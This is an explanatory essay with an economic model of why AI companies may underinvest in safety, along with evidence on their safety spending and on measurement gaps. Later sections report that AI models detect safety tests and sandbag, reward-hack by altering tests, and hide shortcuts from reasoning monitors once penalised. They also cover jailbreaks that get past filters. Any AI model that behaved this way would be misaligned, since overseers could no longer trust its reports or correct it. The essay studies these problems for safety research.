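# Why companies may invest too little in AI safety: missing knowledge or missing incentives

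## The two explanations and a simple model of a company's choice

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend part of their budgets on making their systems safe. They run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. They also train models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse after release. Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power used to find, reduce or contain harm from AI systems. Most of the debate about it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

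Many researchers and officials think these companies spend too little on safety. Judging that requires a standard, since no company can spend without limit and some risk will always remain. Economists start from expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A company underinvests in safety if spending one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm to everyone affected. Once another dollar would prevent less than that, the money would do more good elsewhere.

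The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much society as a whole should spend on reducing this risk. He valued an American life at $10 million, a figure US agencies commonly use, and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI would be worthwhile in most of the cases he tried. He later told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His estimate depends on a rough guess at the risk (around 1% in his baseline), and it does not show how much any single company should spend. But if he is even roughly right, a lot of worthwhile safety work is not being done, and it is not obvious why.

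The knowledge explanation is that companies invest too little in safety because nobody can measure the risks, the remedies or the results well enough to know what to buy. A homeowner with a leaking roof can face the same problem. She pays for every ruined ceiling herself, so she wants to fix the leak. But each roofer she calls gives a different diagnosis, and she cannot check a repair until the next storm, so she puts out a bucket and waits. AI developers may be in a similar position. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge in a new model. Nobody can yet give a robust, numerical assurance that a system will avoid a particular kind of harm.

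The incentive explanation is that the people who decide on safety spending gain too little from it, even when they know what works. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recounts that Ford offered seat belts for only $9 extra in 1956, but its safety campaign gave it no edge over competitors. Buyers' willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give up in price or performance for a safer product, was too low to reward the company. The same essay credits Volvo with recognizing three years later that customers did care about safety, so weak demand need not last. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies have less reason to invest against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms would fall on third parties rather than customers.

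Many writers accept both explanations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, attributes companies' weak internal testing to both limited understanding of the risks and misaligned incentives, which it treats as reinforcing each other. The weight each explanation deserves still matters because it affects which remedies will help. Better tests will not do much if a company has no reason to act on the results. A fine could give it a reason, but will not do much if the company does not know how to prevent the harm.

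### Externalities, public goods and hidden information

The incentive explanation relies on several economic concepts. One is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The arrangement suits the developer and the user, but the harm to the person pictured appears in neither's accounts. Externalities can also affect future people. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh observes that most of the people with a stake in avoiding extinction have not yet been born, so they cannot vote, sue or buy insurance.

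A public good is something that many can use at once and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A published method for making models refuse dangerous requests is a public good because a rival can copy it and the original still works just as well. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety for this reason. Whoever pays for safety work shares the benefits with many others, so each company or country is tempted to wait for others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

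Not all safety work fits that description, though. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish public goods from club goods, which many people can use at once but whose owner can shut people out, such as satellite networks. A safety method that a developer keeps secret is closer to a club good. A filter that stops a bank's chatbot from inventing loan terms mostly benefits the bank, so the bank has good reason to pay for it. The public-good argument is strongest for research that anyone can reuse and for protection against harms that would affect everyone.

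Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. A customer who cannot tell a safer model from a riskier one has little reason to pay extra for it. This differs from the knowledge explanation, in which the developer also doesn't know how safe the model is.

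The law can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay damages in full if they exceed what it is worth. Such a company is called judgment-proof. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this effectively limits an AI company's liability to what it can pay, and the victims bear the rest of the cost.

### The model

None of this gives any sense of size. How much does a company's spending fall if it bears a third of the harm, or if it doubts that its remedies work? A small model helps here. Take a company that is deciding how much to spend on the safety of one system. Its choice depends on five quantities:

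- s is its safety spending.
- H is the harm to everyone affected if the system causes a disaster.
- p0 is the probability of that disaster if the company spends nothing on safety.
- k is effectiveness, or how fast the probability falls with each extra unit of spending. After the company spends s, the probability is p0·exp(−k·s), so every additional billion dollars removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left.
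- b is the share of harm borne, the fraction of the expected harm that the company would itself pay for through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and so on.

The company picks s to make its own total cost as small as possible:

s + b·H·p0·exp(−k·s)

The first term is the safety bill, and the second is the loss the company should expect to suffer itself. Raising s pushes the first term up and the second one down. To find the best balance, take the slope of the total with respect to s and set it to zero:

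1 − k·b·H·p0·exp(−k·s) = 0

The 1 is the cost of another dollar of spending. The other part is the saving that this dollar brings the company, which shrinks as spending grows. Rearranging gives exp(k·s) = k·b·H·p0, and taking logarithms gives the best level of spending:

s* = ln(k·b·H·p0) / k

This holds only if k·b·H·p0, the amount the first dollar of spending saves the company, is greater than 1. Otherwise, the company does best to spend nothing, because each later dollar saves less than the first.

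Gordon and Loeb (2002) used this kind of model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* to work out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data from attack. One of the two families of risk curves they analysed has exactly this exponential form, and they found the same stopping rule and the same zone of zero spending. In one of their numerical examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, a firm should spend nothing extra if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of succeeding, because the data are already fairly safe. It should also spend nothing extra if the chance is above about 70%, because such exposed data cost too much to protect.

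### A worked example

Let H be $500 billion, p0 be 2% and k be 0.5 per billion dollars. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company. If the company spends nothing on safety, the expected harm is $10 billion. Each billion dollars of safety spending cuts the remaining probability by about 39%, so the first billion lowers it from 2% to about 1.2%.

| Share of harm borne (b) | Believed effectiveness (k) | What the first dollar saves the company | Spending | Probability left, if k is right |
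|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $5.00 | $3.2 billion | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | $1.50 | $0.8 billion | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $0.50 | nothing | 2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | $2.50 | $3.7 billion | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | $1.00 | nothing | 2% |

Weak incentives alone can make a company spend too little on safety. The company in this example knows exactly how dangerous its system is and what would make it safer. If it bears all the harm, it spends about $3.2 billion, which is also the right amount for everyone affected, because its costs and society's are then the same. If it bears 30% of the harm, it spends about $0.8 billion. The missing $2.4 billion would have prevented roughly $4.7 billion of expected harm, but only about $1.4 billion of that would have fallen on the company, and the other $3.3 billion on other people. Spending stops once b, the company's share of the harm, drops to one fifth, so at 10% the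 company spends nothing.

Spending does not always fall as sharply as it does in the table. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) imagines an accident that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would do $5 trillion of damage, at a company with only $400 billion to lose. The company therefore bears 8% of the harm. In his calculation it spends $13.3 million, which is 38% of the $35.2 million society would want. The formula above reproduces both figures if k is about 0.115 per million dollars. The first dollar in his example prevents about $57 of expected harm, against $5 in the table, so even a company with a small stake pays for the cheap early reductions. How much a low b reduces spending therefore depends on how much harm the available remedies prevent per dollar.

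If b stays at 1 but the company believes k is lower, so that its remedies seem half as effective, it spends more on them, about $3.7 billion instead of $3.2 billion. Each dollar achieves less, but more of the risk also remains after any given amount of spending, so it takes more spending to reach the point where another dollar isn't worth it. At k = 0.1, the company thinks the remedies are too weak to be worth buying and spends nothing.

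Spending peaks at just under $3.7 billion, or about 37% of the $10 billion expected loss, when k is about 0.27. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss for either of their families of curves. Mathematicians have since extended the result to many other curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*.

So doubt about how well remedies work lowers spending only when the company believes they are weak enough. If the true k is 0.5, the company spends less than the right amount only if it believes k is below about 0.18, a little over a third of the true value. Milder pessimism makes it overspend. Better measurement could therefore also both reduce spending and improve safety, if it led companies to replace a mediocre remedy with a good one.

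This result concerns doubt about the rate at which money reduces risk. Other kinds of doubt lower spending more readily. Jones uses the same exponential curve but adds a floor, because some of the risk may remain however much is spent. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the risk. With the same floor in the example above, a company with b = 1 and k = 0.5 would spend $1.8 billion instead of $3.2 billion. Doubt about the danger itself also lowers spending directly. The quantities b, H and p0 enter the formula only as a product, so an outsider who sees only what a company spends cannot tell whether it underestimates the danger or bears only part of the harm. A company that bears all of the harm but puts its probability at 0.6% spends the same $0.8 billion as one that knows the true 2% and bears 30%.

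A low figure also doesn't prove that anyone is underinvesting. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and the remedies, counting the harm to everyone alive. In a third of them, the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was small and the remedy ineffective. In his baseline, the first dollar spent brings about three dollars of benefit, but it would not be worth spending if remedies were one-fifth as effective.

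### What the model leaves out

The company in the model has no rivals. In reality, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Gilson reports that Jones sees this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Rivalry need not always reduce safety, however, and a working paper described by UChicago Harris (2026) suggests that its effect may depend a good deal on the structure of the market.

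The model also leaves out time, because the company decides once, with fixed beliefs. Maryland Smith (2026), the University of Maryland's business school, reasonably notes that a firm using Gordon and Loeb's version can update its inputs as it learns more. But the model includes no benefit from seeking new information, so a safety evaluation that reveals whether a remedy works, without itself reducing any risk, counts only as a cost. This is a serious gap when one of the two explanations is missing knowledge, because a company that believes k is 0.1 might do well to pay for a test of that belief before giving up.

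The model also assumes that safety spending protects only the company's own system, but shared research protects other companies' systems too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer whose safety training benefits every firm that builds products on its AI model. The firms respond by cutting their own safety work, though never by enough to lower the total. The developer may still invest too little because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety training to those firms. The paper covers only everyday errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

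Gordon and Loeb set a similar limit on their model, which assumes that a firm cares only about average losses. They warned that this assumption is unrealistic when a loss could be catastrophic. A company especially averse to ruin would spend more than the formula implies. They also assumed that safety has no fixed costs. If a company needs a whole team and a laboratory before it can reduce any risk, it will sometimes spend nothing where the formula recommends a modest sum.

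Finally, the company in the model does not choose how powerful a system to build. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on the balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. A company that doubles its safety budget while building a much more dangerous system can run a greater risk than before.

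## What is known about how much companies spend on safety

In the model of a company's choice, safety spending is a known number, s, but outsiders don't know that number for real companies. No frontier developer appears to publish an audited total for safety, so researchers and journalists rely on company accounts, pledges, staff counts and lists of publications. Each of these covers a different part of the spending, and some cover very little.

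### Company accounts

The best financial evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. To do this, a US company must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, that includes its accounts and describes the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on October 26, and the company had amended it three times by November 17. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes it as the first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances. The audit covers the annual accounts for 2025 but not the figures for the first nine months of 2026, when revenue was more than seven times that of all of 2025.

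Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Computing and infrastructure took $8.95 billion of this, personnel $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships $3.17 billion, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else. Franzen gives no separate figure for safety, or even for research as a whole. A safety researcher's salary would fall under personnel, while the chips she uses would fall under computing, along with the cost of training new models and serving customers.

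The amended filing added third-quarter figures. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the nine months to September, against revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Total operating expenses were therefore about $34.5 billion, of which computing and infrastructure made up 55%.

Even if Anthropic reported safety spending separately, the figure would need careful interpretation, because total operating expenses change so much. They rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic had spent $500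 million on safety in each quarter, safety's share would have dropped from 4.7% to 2.9% without any reduction in safety work. Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic increasingly leases computing equipment directly instead of buying cloud services, and that it spreads the cost of those leases over time. This also makes computing expenses hard to compare across years.

The most useful figures on research costs are estimates for 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Using reports in The Information, it estimated Anthropic's total expenses at $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research and development computing, $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative because it had them second-hand, but the revenue it assumed, $4.5 billion, is close to the $4.6 billion in the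 audited accounts.

Epoch AI broke down the expenses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in the same way, using documents they published when they sold shares in January 2026. Research computing was the largest expense at all three companies, at 45% of the total for MiniMax, 59% for Z.ai and 42% for Anthropic. The breakdowns have no safety category and don't show how much of that research concerns safety.

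Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, so state law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Such companies must balance their shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort and not results. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

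Chakravorti has a stake in this, since he compiled a register of AI harms that he wants such reports to draw on, but his complaint is still relevant to the model. A description of effort could help establish s, the amount spent on safety, if it included the cost, but only results could help establish k, the rate at which that spending reduces risk.

How a company describes its safety effort also depends on its audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely and concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tries to sound like a normal business. This is one blogger's interpretation, but it is plausible because investors want a return. When Anthropic addresses regulators or potential recruits, it has a reason to make its safety effort look large.

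### Where safety ends and product development begins

A company that wanted to report its safety spending would first have to decide what to count. Training a model to follow instructions is a hard case, because customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, and such a model is also less likely to do harm by accident. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions using human ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When asked to be respectful, the newly trained models also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3.

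Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so how much a company spends on a piece of safety work is a poor guide to how much that work achieves.

Other activities also serve both safety and business purposes. Filters that block misuse protect the public and help the company avoid lawsuits. Guarding a model's files against theft stops both criminals and competitors from copying it. Accountants call such shared expenses joint costs, and there is no single correct way to divide them between the two purposes.

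Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 can show how much depends on the choice. The shares in the table below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of Anthropic's actual spending. They assign part of the research computing, part of the computing that serves customers, and part of the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs to four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Invented shares | Cost | Running total, as a share of all expenses |
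|---|---|---|---|
| Research and tests done only for safety | 5% of research computing, 10% of staff and other | $495 million | 5.1% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests | 15% of research computing, 10% of staff and other | $905 million | 14.4% |
| Filters and monitoring for misuse | 5% of customer computing, 5% of staff and other | $280 million | 17.3% |
| Security against theft of models | 5% of staff and other | $145 million | 18.8% |

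The company spends about $0.5 billion on safety, or 5% of its expenses, under a narrow definition that includes only the first row, and about $1.8 billion, or 19%, under a broad one. About two-thirds of the difference depends on whether all of the training in the second row counts as safety. A company could defend either answer in good faith, but it could also pick the one that suits its audience.

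One way to measure safety spending is to count only what a company spends beyond what it would if it cared only about sales. This excludes most instruction training, because customers want it anyway. A broader definition counts all spending that reduces harm. The model uses the broader definition because the probability of a disaster depends on what a company does, regardless of its motive. But the incentive explanation predicts that companies will fund safety work that also helps sales and neglect the rest, so the broad total can be large while work that brings in no revenue gets very little. An outsider would need both figures to test that explanation.

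Both definitions also leave out sales that a company gives up. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken only a commercial rule, and Anthropic would save computing costs by dropping them. But if it cut them all off, it could lose more than the entire broad figure in the table, and the loss would never appear as an expense. Sales lost by delaying a release for more testing don't appear as an expense either.

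### Pledges of computing power

OpenAI made the best-known numerical promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date, over four years. Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

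Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI does not appear to have published usage figures that would confirm or refute this, but Leike's public complaint supports the report, so it is probably right in substance.

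The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company kept adding more. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, it could have kept the pledge while safety's share fell from 20% to under 7% after one year and about 2% after two. The wording also did not specify whether the team would get a fifth of that 2023 computing power for all four years or a much smaller amount each year that added up to a fifth by the end.

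ABC News reports that Anthropic has more recently pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. At Sacra's $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% would be worth $75 billion, about 40 times the broad figure in the table. But public benefit covers much more than AI safety, and the pledge is a one-off gift of shares, not a yearly budget. Any money that goes to outside groups would also count as charitable funding rather than the company's own safety work.

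### Staff counts

Counting safety staff avoids the problem of swings in the price of computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff there working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is his estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. When a company breaks up a safety team, some members may continue similar work in other departments, so the count can fall by more than the work does. A count can also overstate how much work is being done. The size of the Superalignment team in early 2024, for example, would not have reflected the shortage of chips that Leike complained about.

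The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collects information directly from companies. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the questionnaire for an earlier edition of its index, had 34 questions, most of them multiple choice. The institute told companies they could skip any that were difficult or inconvenient. Anthropic answered some questions, such as those on outside testing, by pointing to documents it had already published.

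In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Only five of the companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026); Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Any staff numbers given in the survey are voluntary and unaudited. If the companies that do least on safety are also the least willing to answer, an average of the answers will be too high. The grades rest largely on published policies, research and disclosures and do not measure budgets, so they cannot replace the missing numbers.

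### Published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. A language model read only the title of each item and estimated the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve to estimate how the safety share of each company's output changed over time.

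Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall surprised the author, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023. The author also offered a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while its product teams, such as the one behind its programming tool Claude Code, began to publish more. If a company publishes ten safety posts a year and its other posts rise from five to fifteen, safety's share drops from 67% to 40% even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed.

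The author admits that the items are hard to compare across companies. A paper in an index is less significant than a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posting than Anthropic does. The periods also differ, with OpenAI's posts going back to 2016, Anthropic's to 2021 and Google DeepMind's papers only to 2023. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so one extra safety post can change a year's share by more than ten percentage points. Rounding adds further noise, because a title that the model rates 51% likely to be about safety counts in full, while one rated 49% does not count at all.

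The count is also a poor measure of spending because it gives a post about a month of one person's work the same weight as one about a project that used thousands of chips. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret, while published safety research can improve their reputation and reveals few trade secrets. Safety's share of publications therefore probably overstates its share of research budgets. The size of the error is unknown and could change from year to year as companies become more or less secretive. The trends are at most weak evidence about what each company chooses to show the public.

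Companies have also become less open about their models overall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in 2025, after an improvement the year before. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies were especially secretive about the computing power they used for training, which outsiders would need to know to estimate research budgets. According to Stanford HAI, developers of frontier models also rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, so it is hard for outsiders to see either how much companies spend on safety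 or what effect the spending has.

### Can anyone infer underinvestment from this?

Even if a company published an audited figure for its safety spending, using a definition everyone accepted, the figure would not show whether the company was underinvesting. That depends on what additional spending would achieve, and the figure would show only how much the company had already spent.

Comparing two companies' safety budgets doesn't solve this, because the safer company may spend less. In the earlier worked example, the company that bears all of the harm does best to spend $3.2 billion, which leaves a 0.4% chance of disaster. A rival with the same system but remedies twice as effective does best to spend $2.3 billion, which leaves a 0.2% chance.

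Safety's share of a company's budget can mislead in a similar way. If the expected harm in the example doubles because the company builds a more dangerous system, the best level of safety spending rises from $3.2 billion to $4.6 billion, or 43%. If the company's total costs also doubled, safety's share would fall even though the company was still spending the right amount. Anthropic's computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 were more than four times those of a year earlier. A falling safety share would be unsurprising at a company growing that fast and wouldn't prove neglect.

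The figures are more useful as an upper limit on what companies could be spending. Jones estimates that society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing extinction risk, which is roughly $300 billion in the United States. Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about $46 billion. If 19% of that went to safety, as in the broad definition above, the company would be spending nearly $9 billion a year. More than 30 companies would have to spend that much to reach Jones's figure, and government and charitable spending would have to be enormous to make up the difference. So if Jones is roughly right about the danger and the remedies, society as a whole is spending too little under any definition of safety spending.

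However, this argument depends mostly on Jones's assumptions and very little on the spending data. In a third of his simulations, it was best to spend nothing, and someone who finds those simulations more plausible could accept every figure here and still see no underinvestment. The argument also applies only to society's total spending, so it cannot show that Anthropic or any other company spends less than the right amount for that company.

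The missing figures do not favour either explanation of low spending. Companies would have a reason to report safety spending if investors and customers rewarded it, so the lack of reporting is consistent with weak incentives. But missing knowledge could also explain it, because a company that could not tell which parts of its work reduce risk would struggle to produce a meaningful figure even if investors asked for one.

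## The case that knowledge is missing

People who favour the knowledge explanation think that even a well-meaning company with a generous budget would struggle to decide what to spend it on. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, or on how far companies can reduce them outside the laboratory. Stanford HAI reports a survey in which 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, ahead of budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). This is weak evidence about frontier developers, because most of these organisations only use AI, and "knowledge" could mean little more than staff training. Managers may also find it easier to admit ignorance than unwillingness to pay.

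### Three gaps

"Missing knowledge" can refer to three different gaps: the size of the risk, the effect of remedies, and proof of safety to outsiders.

In the model of a company's choice, the size of the risk depends on p0, the probability of disaster without any safety spending, and H, the harm a disaster would do. A wrong estimate of either can completely change how much the company should spend. In the earlier worked example, H is $500 billion, k is 0.5 per billion dollars and the company bears all the harm. The company should then spend nothing if p0 is 0.1%, but $6.4 billion if p0 is 10%.

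A remedy's effect, k, is the rate at which spending on it lowers the probability of disaster. A company needs to know k to set its budget and to choose between remedies. In the worked example, the weaker remedy cost more and left more risk, so a company that can't tell which remedy is stronger may pay more for the worse one.

The model has no separate symbol for proof that a system is safe. A developer may have good reason to believe its system is safe but be unable to convince a customer, insurer or regulator, who then cannot reward it for being safer than its rivals. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in how the United Kingdom oversees AI. Bengio and colleagues add that no standardised outside audits exist for the safety frameworks that developers publish.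 There is also no established way to check a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

It can be hard for a company to prove to outsiders that a model is safe, since the most convincing evidence that it cannot help build a weapon may itself contain dangerous details. But how much outsiders can verify also depends partly on what companies choose to show them. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's so that they can verify its safety practices.

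### Why safety is hard to measure

The worst harms are rare, so companies have no record of losses to learn from. Suppose each new frontier model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of seeing no disaster in 20 releases is 67%, so a clean record that long is weak evidence of safety. Ruling out a 2% risk with 95% confidence would take about 150 releases without a disaster. Showing that safety spending had cut the risk to 0.4% would take about 750, and by then the models would be very different. Insurers have the same problem when setting premiums.

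Smaller incidents are more common, but they are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database over-represents highly visible cases and those reported in English-language media. It also doesn't record how often people used AI without incident, so the increase could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or better reporting.

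Other industries estimate the chance of a rare disaster from the known failure rates of individual parts. For a nuclear meltdown, these parts include pumps, valves and backup generators. AI researchers have no similar list of parts. A model stores what it has learned across billions of numbers, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

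Safety evaluations can cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored almost the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

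Test results also depend on the format of the test. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, compared attacks that use a single message with attacks that unfold over a conversation. The difference in success rate between the two formats was 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite, so a company could not correct a single-message score by adding a fixed margin.

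Models also now score so high on some safety tests that the results barely distinguish one model from another. HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford, covers social bias, self-harm, harassment and similar problems. Stanford HAI found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on it. A company that doubled its safety effort might see no change in its score, even if its model had become much safer in ways the tests don't cover.

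Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that some models in experiments have deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety* carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

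This problem is worse than ordinary measurement error because running more tests doesn't reduce it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running a million more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in that wrong estimate.

### When a measure becomes a target

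A measure can also stop working because somebody rewards good scores on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. It is a particular danger in AI because training works by rewarding scores, often millions of times.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model that has to fix a program might alter the test that checks the program. If developers penalise a model for writing about shortcuts, it can learn to stop taking them or just to stop mentioning them. Mowshowitz therefore argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

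*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the features of the solutions are a good guide to actual shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

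Anyone who watched only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming much more honest. Google could tell otherwise because it could also inspect the solutions themselves. For many serious harms no such second check exists, and a company would have only evidence like the 61% fall.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the penalty is the likely cause, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without it. Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Both companies had strong reasons to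 avoid the error, since it damaged a tool they rely on. Missing knowledge explains such cases more easily than a simple lack of incentives does, although a company in less of a hurry might have caught the mistake sooner.

### How much is known about safeguards

The evidence on remedies is better than the measurement problems might suggest. One useful source is AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. One part sends models plainly worded harmful requests, as an ordinary user might. Another adds jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

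Most systems earn a grade of Good or Very Good in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI. Nearly all of them do worse under attack, and some drop by a full grade or more. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap, defined as the share of acceptable answers before the attack minus the share during it, with the same graders judging both. MLCommons found that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in ordinary use.

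The grade under ordinary use is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a person planning a crime will not give up after one refusal. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The benchmark may also overstate the models' resistance to misuse, since it uses already public attacks that developers have had a chance to block.

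Outsiders also can't use these results to choose a safer model. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* withholds the names of the systems, so a buyer who wanted to pay extra for resistance to attack couldn't tell which products have more of it. The systems with published grades are also mostly from 2024 and 2025.

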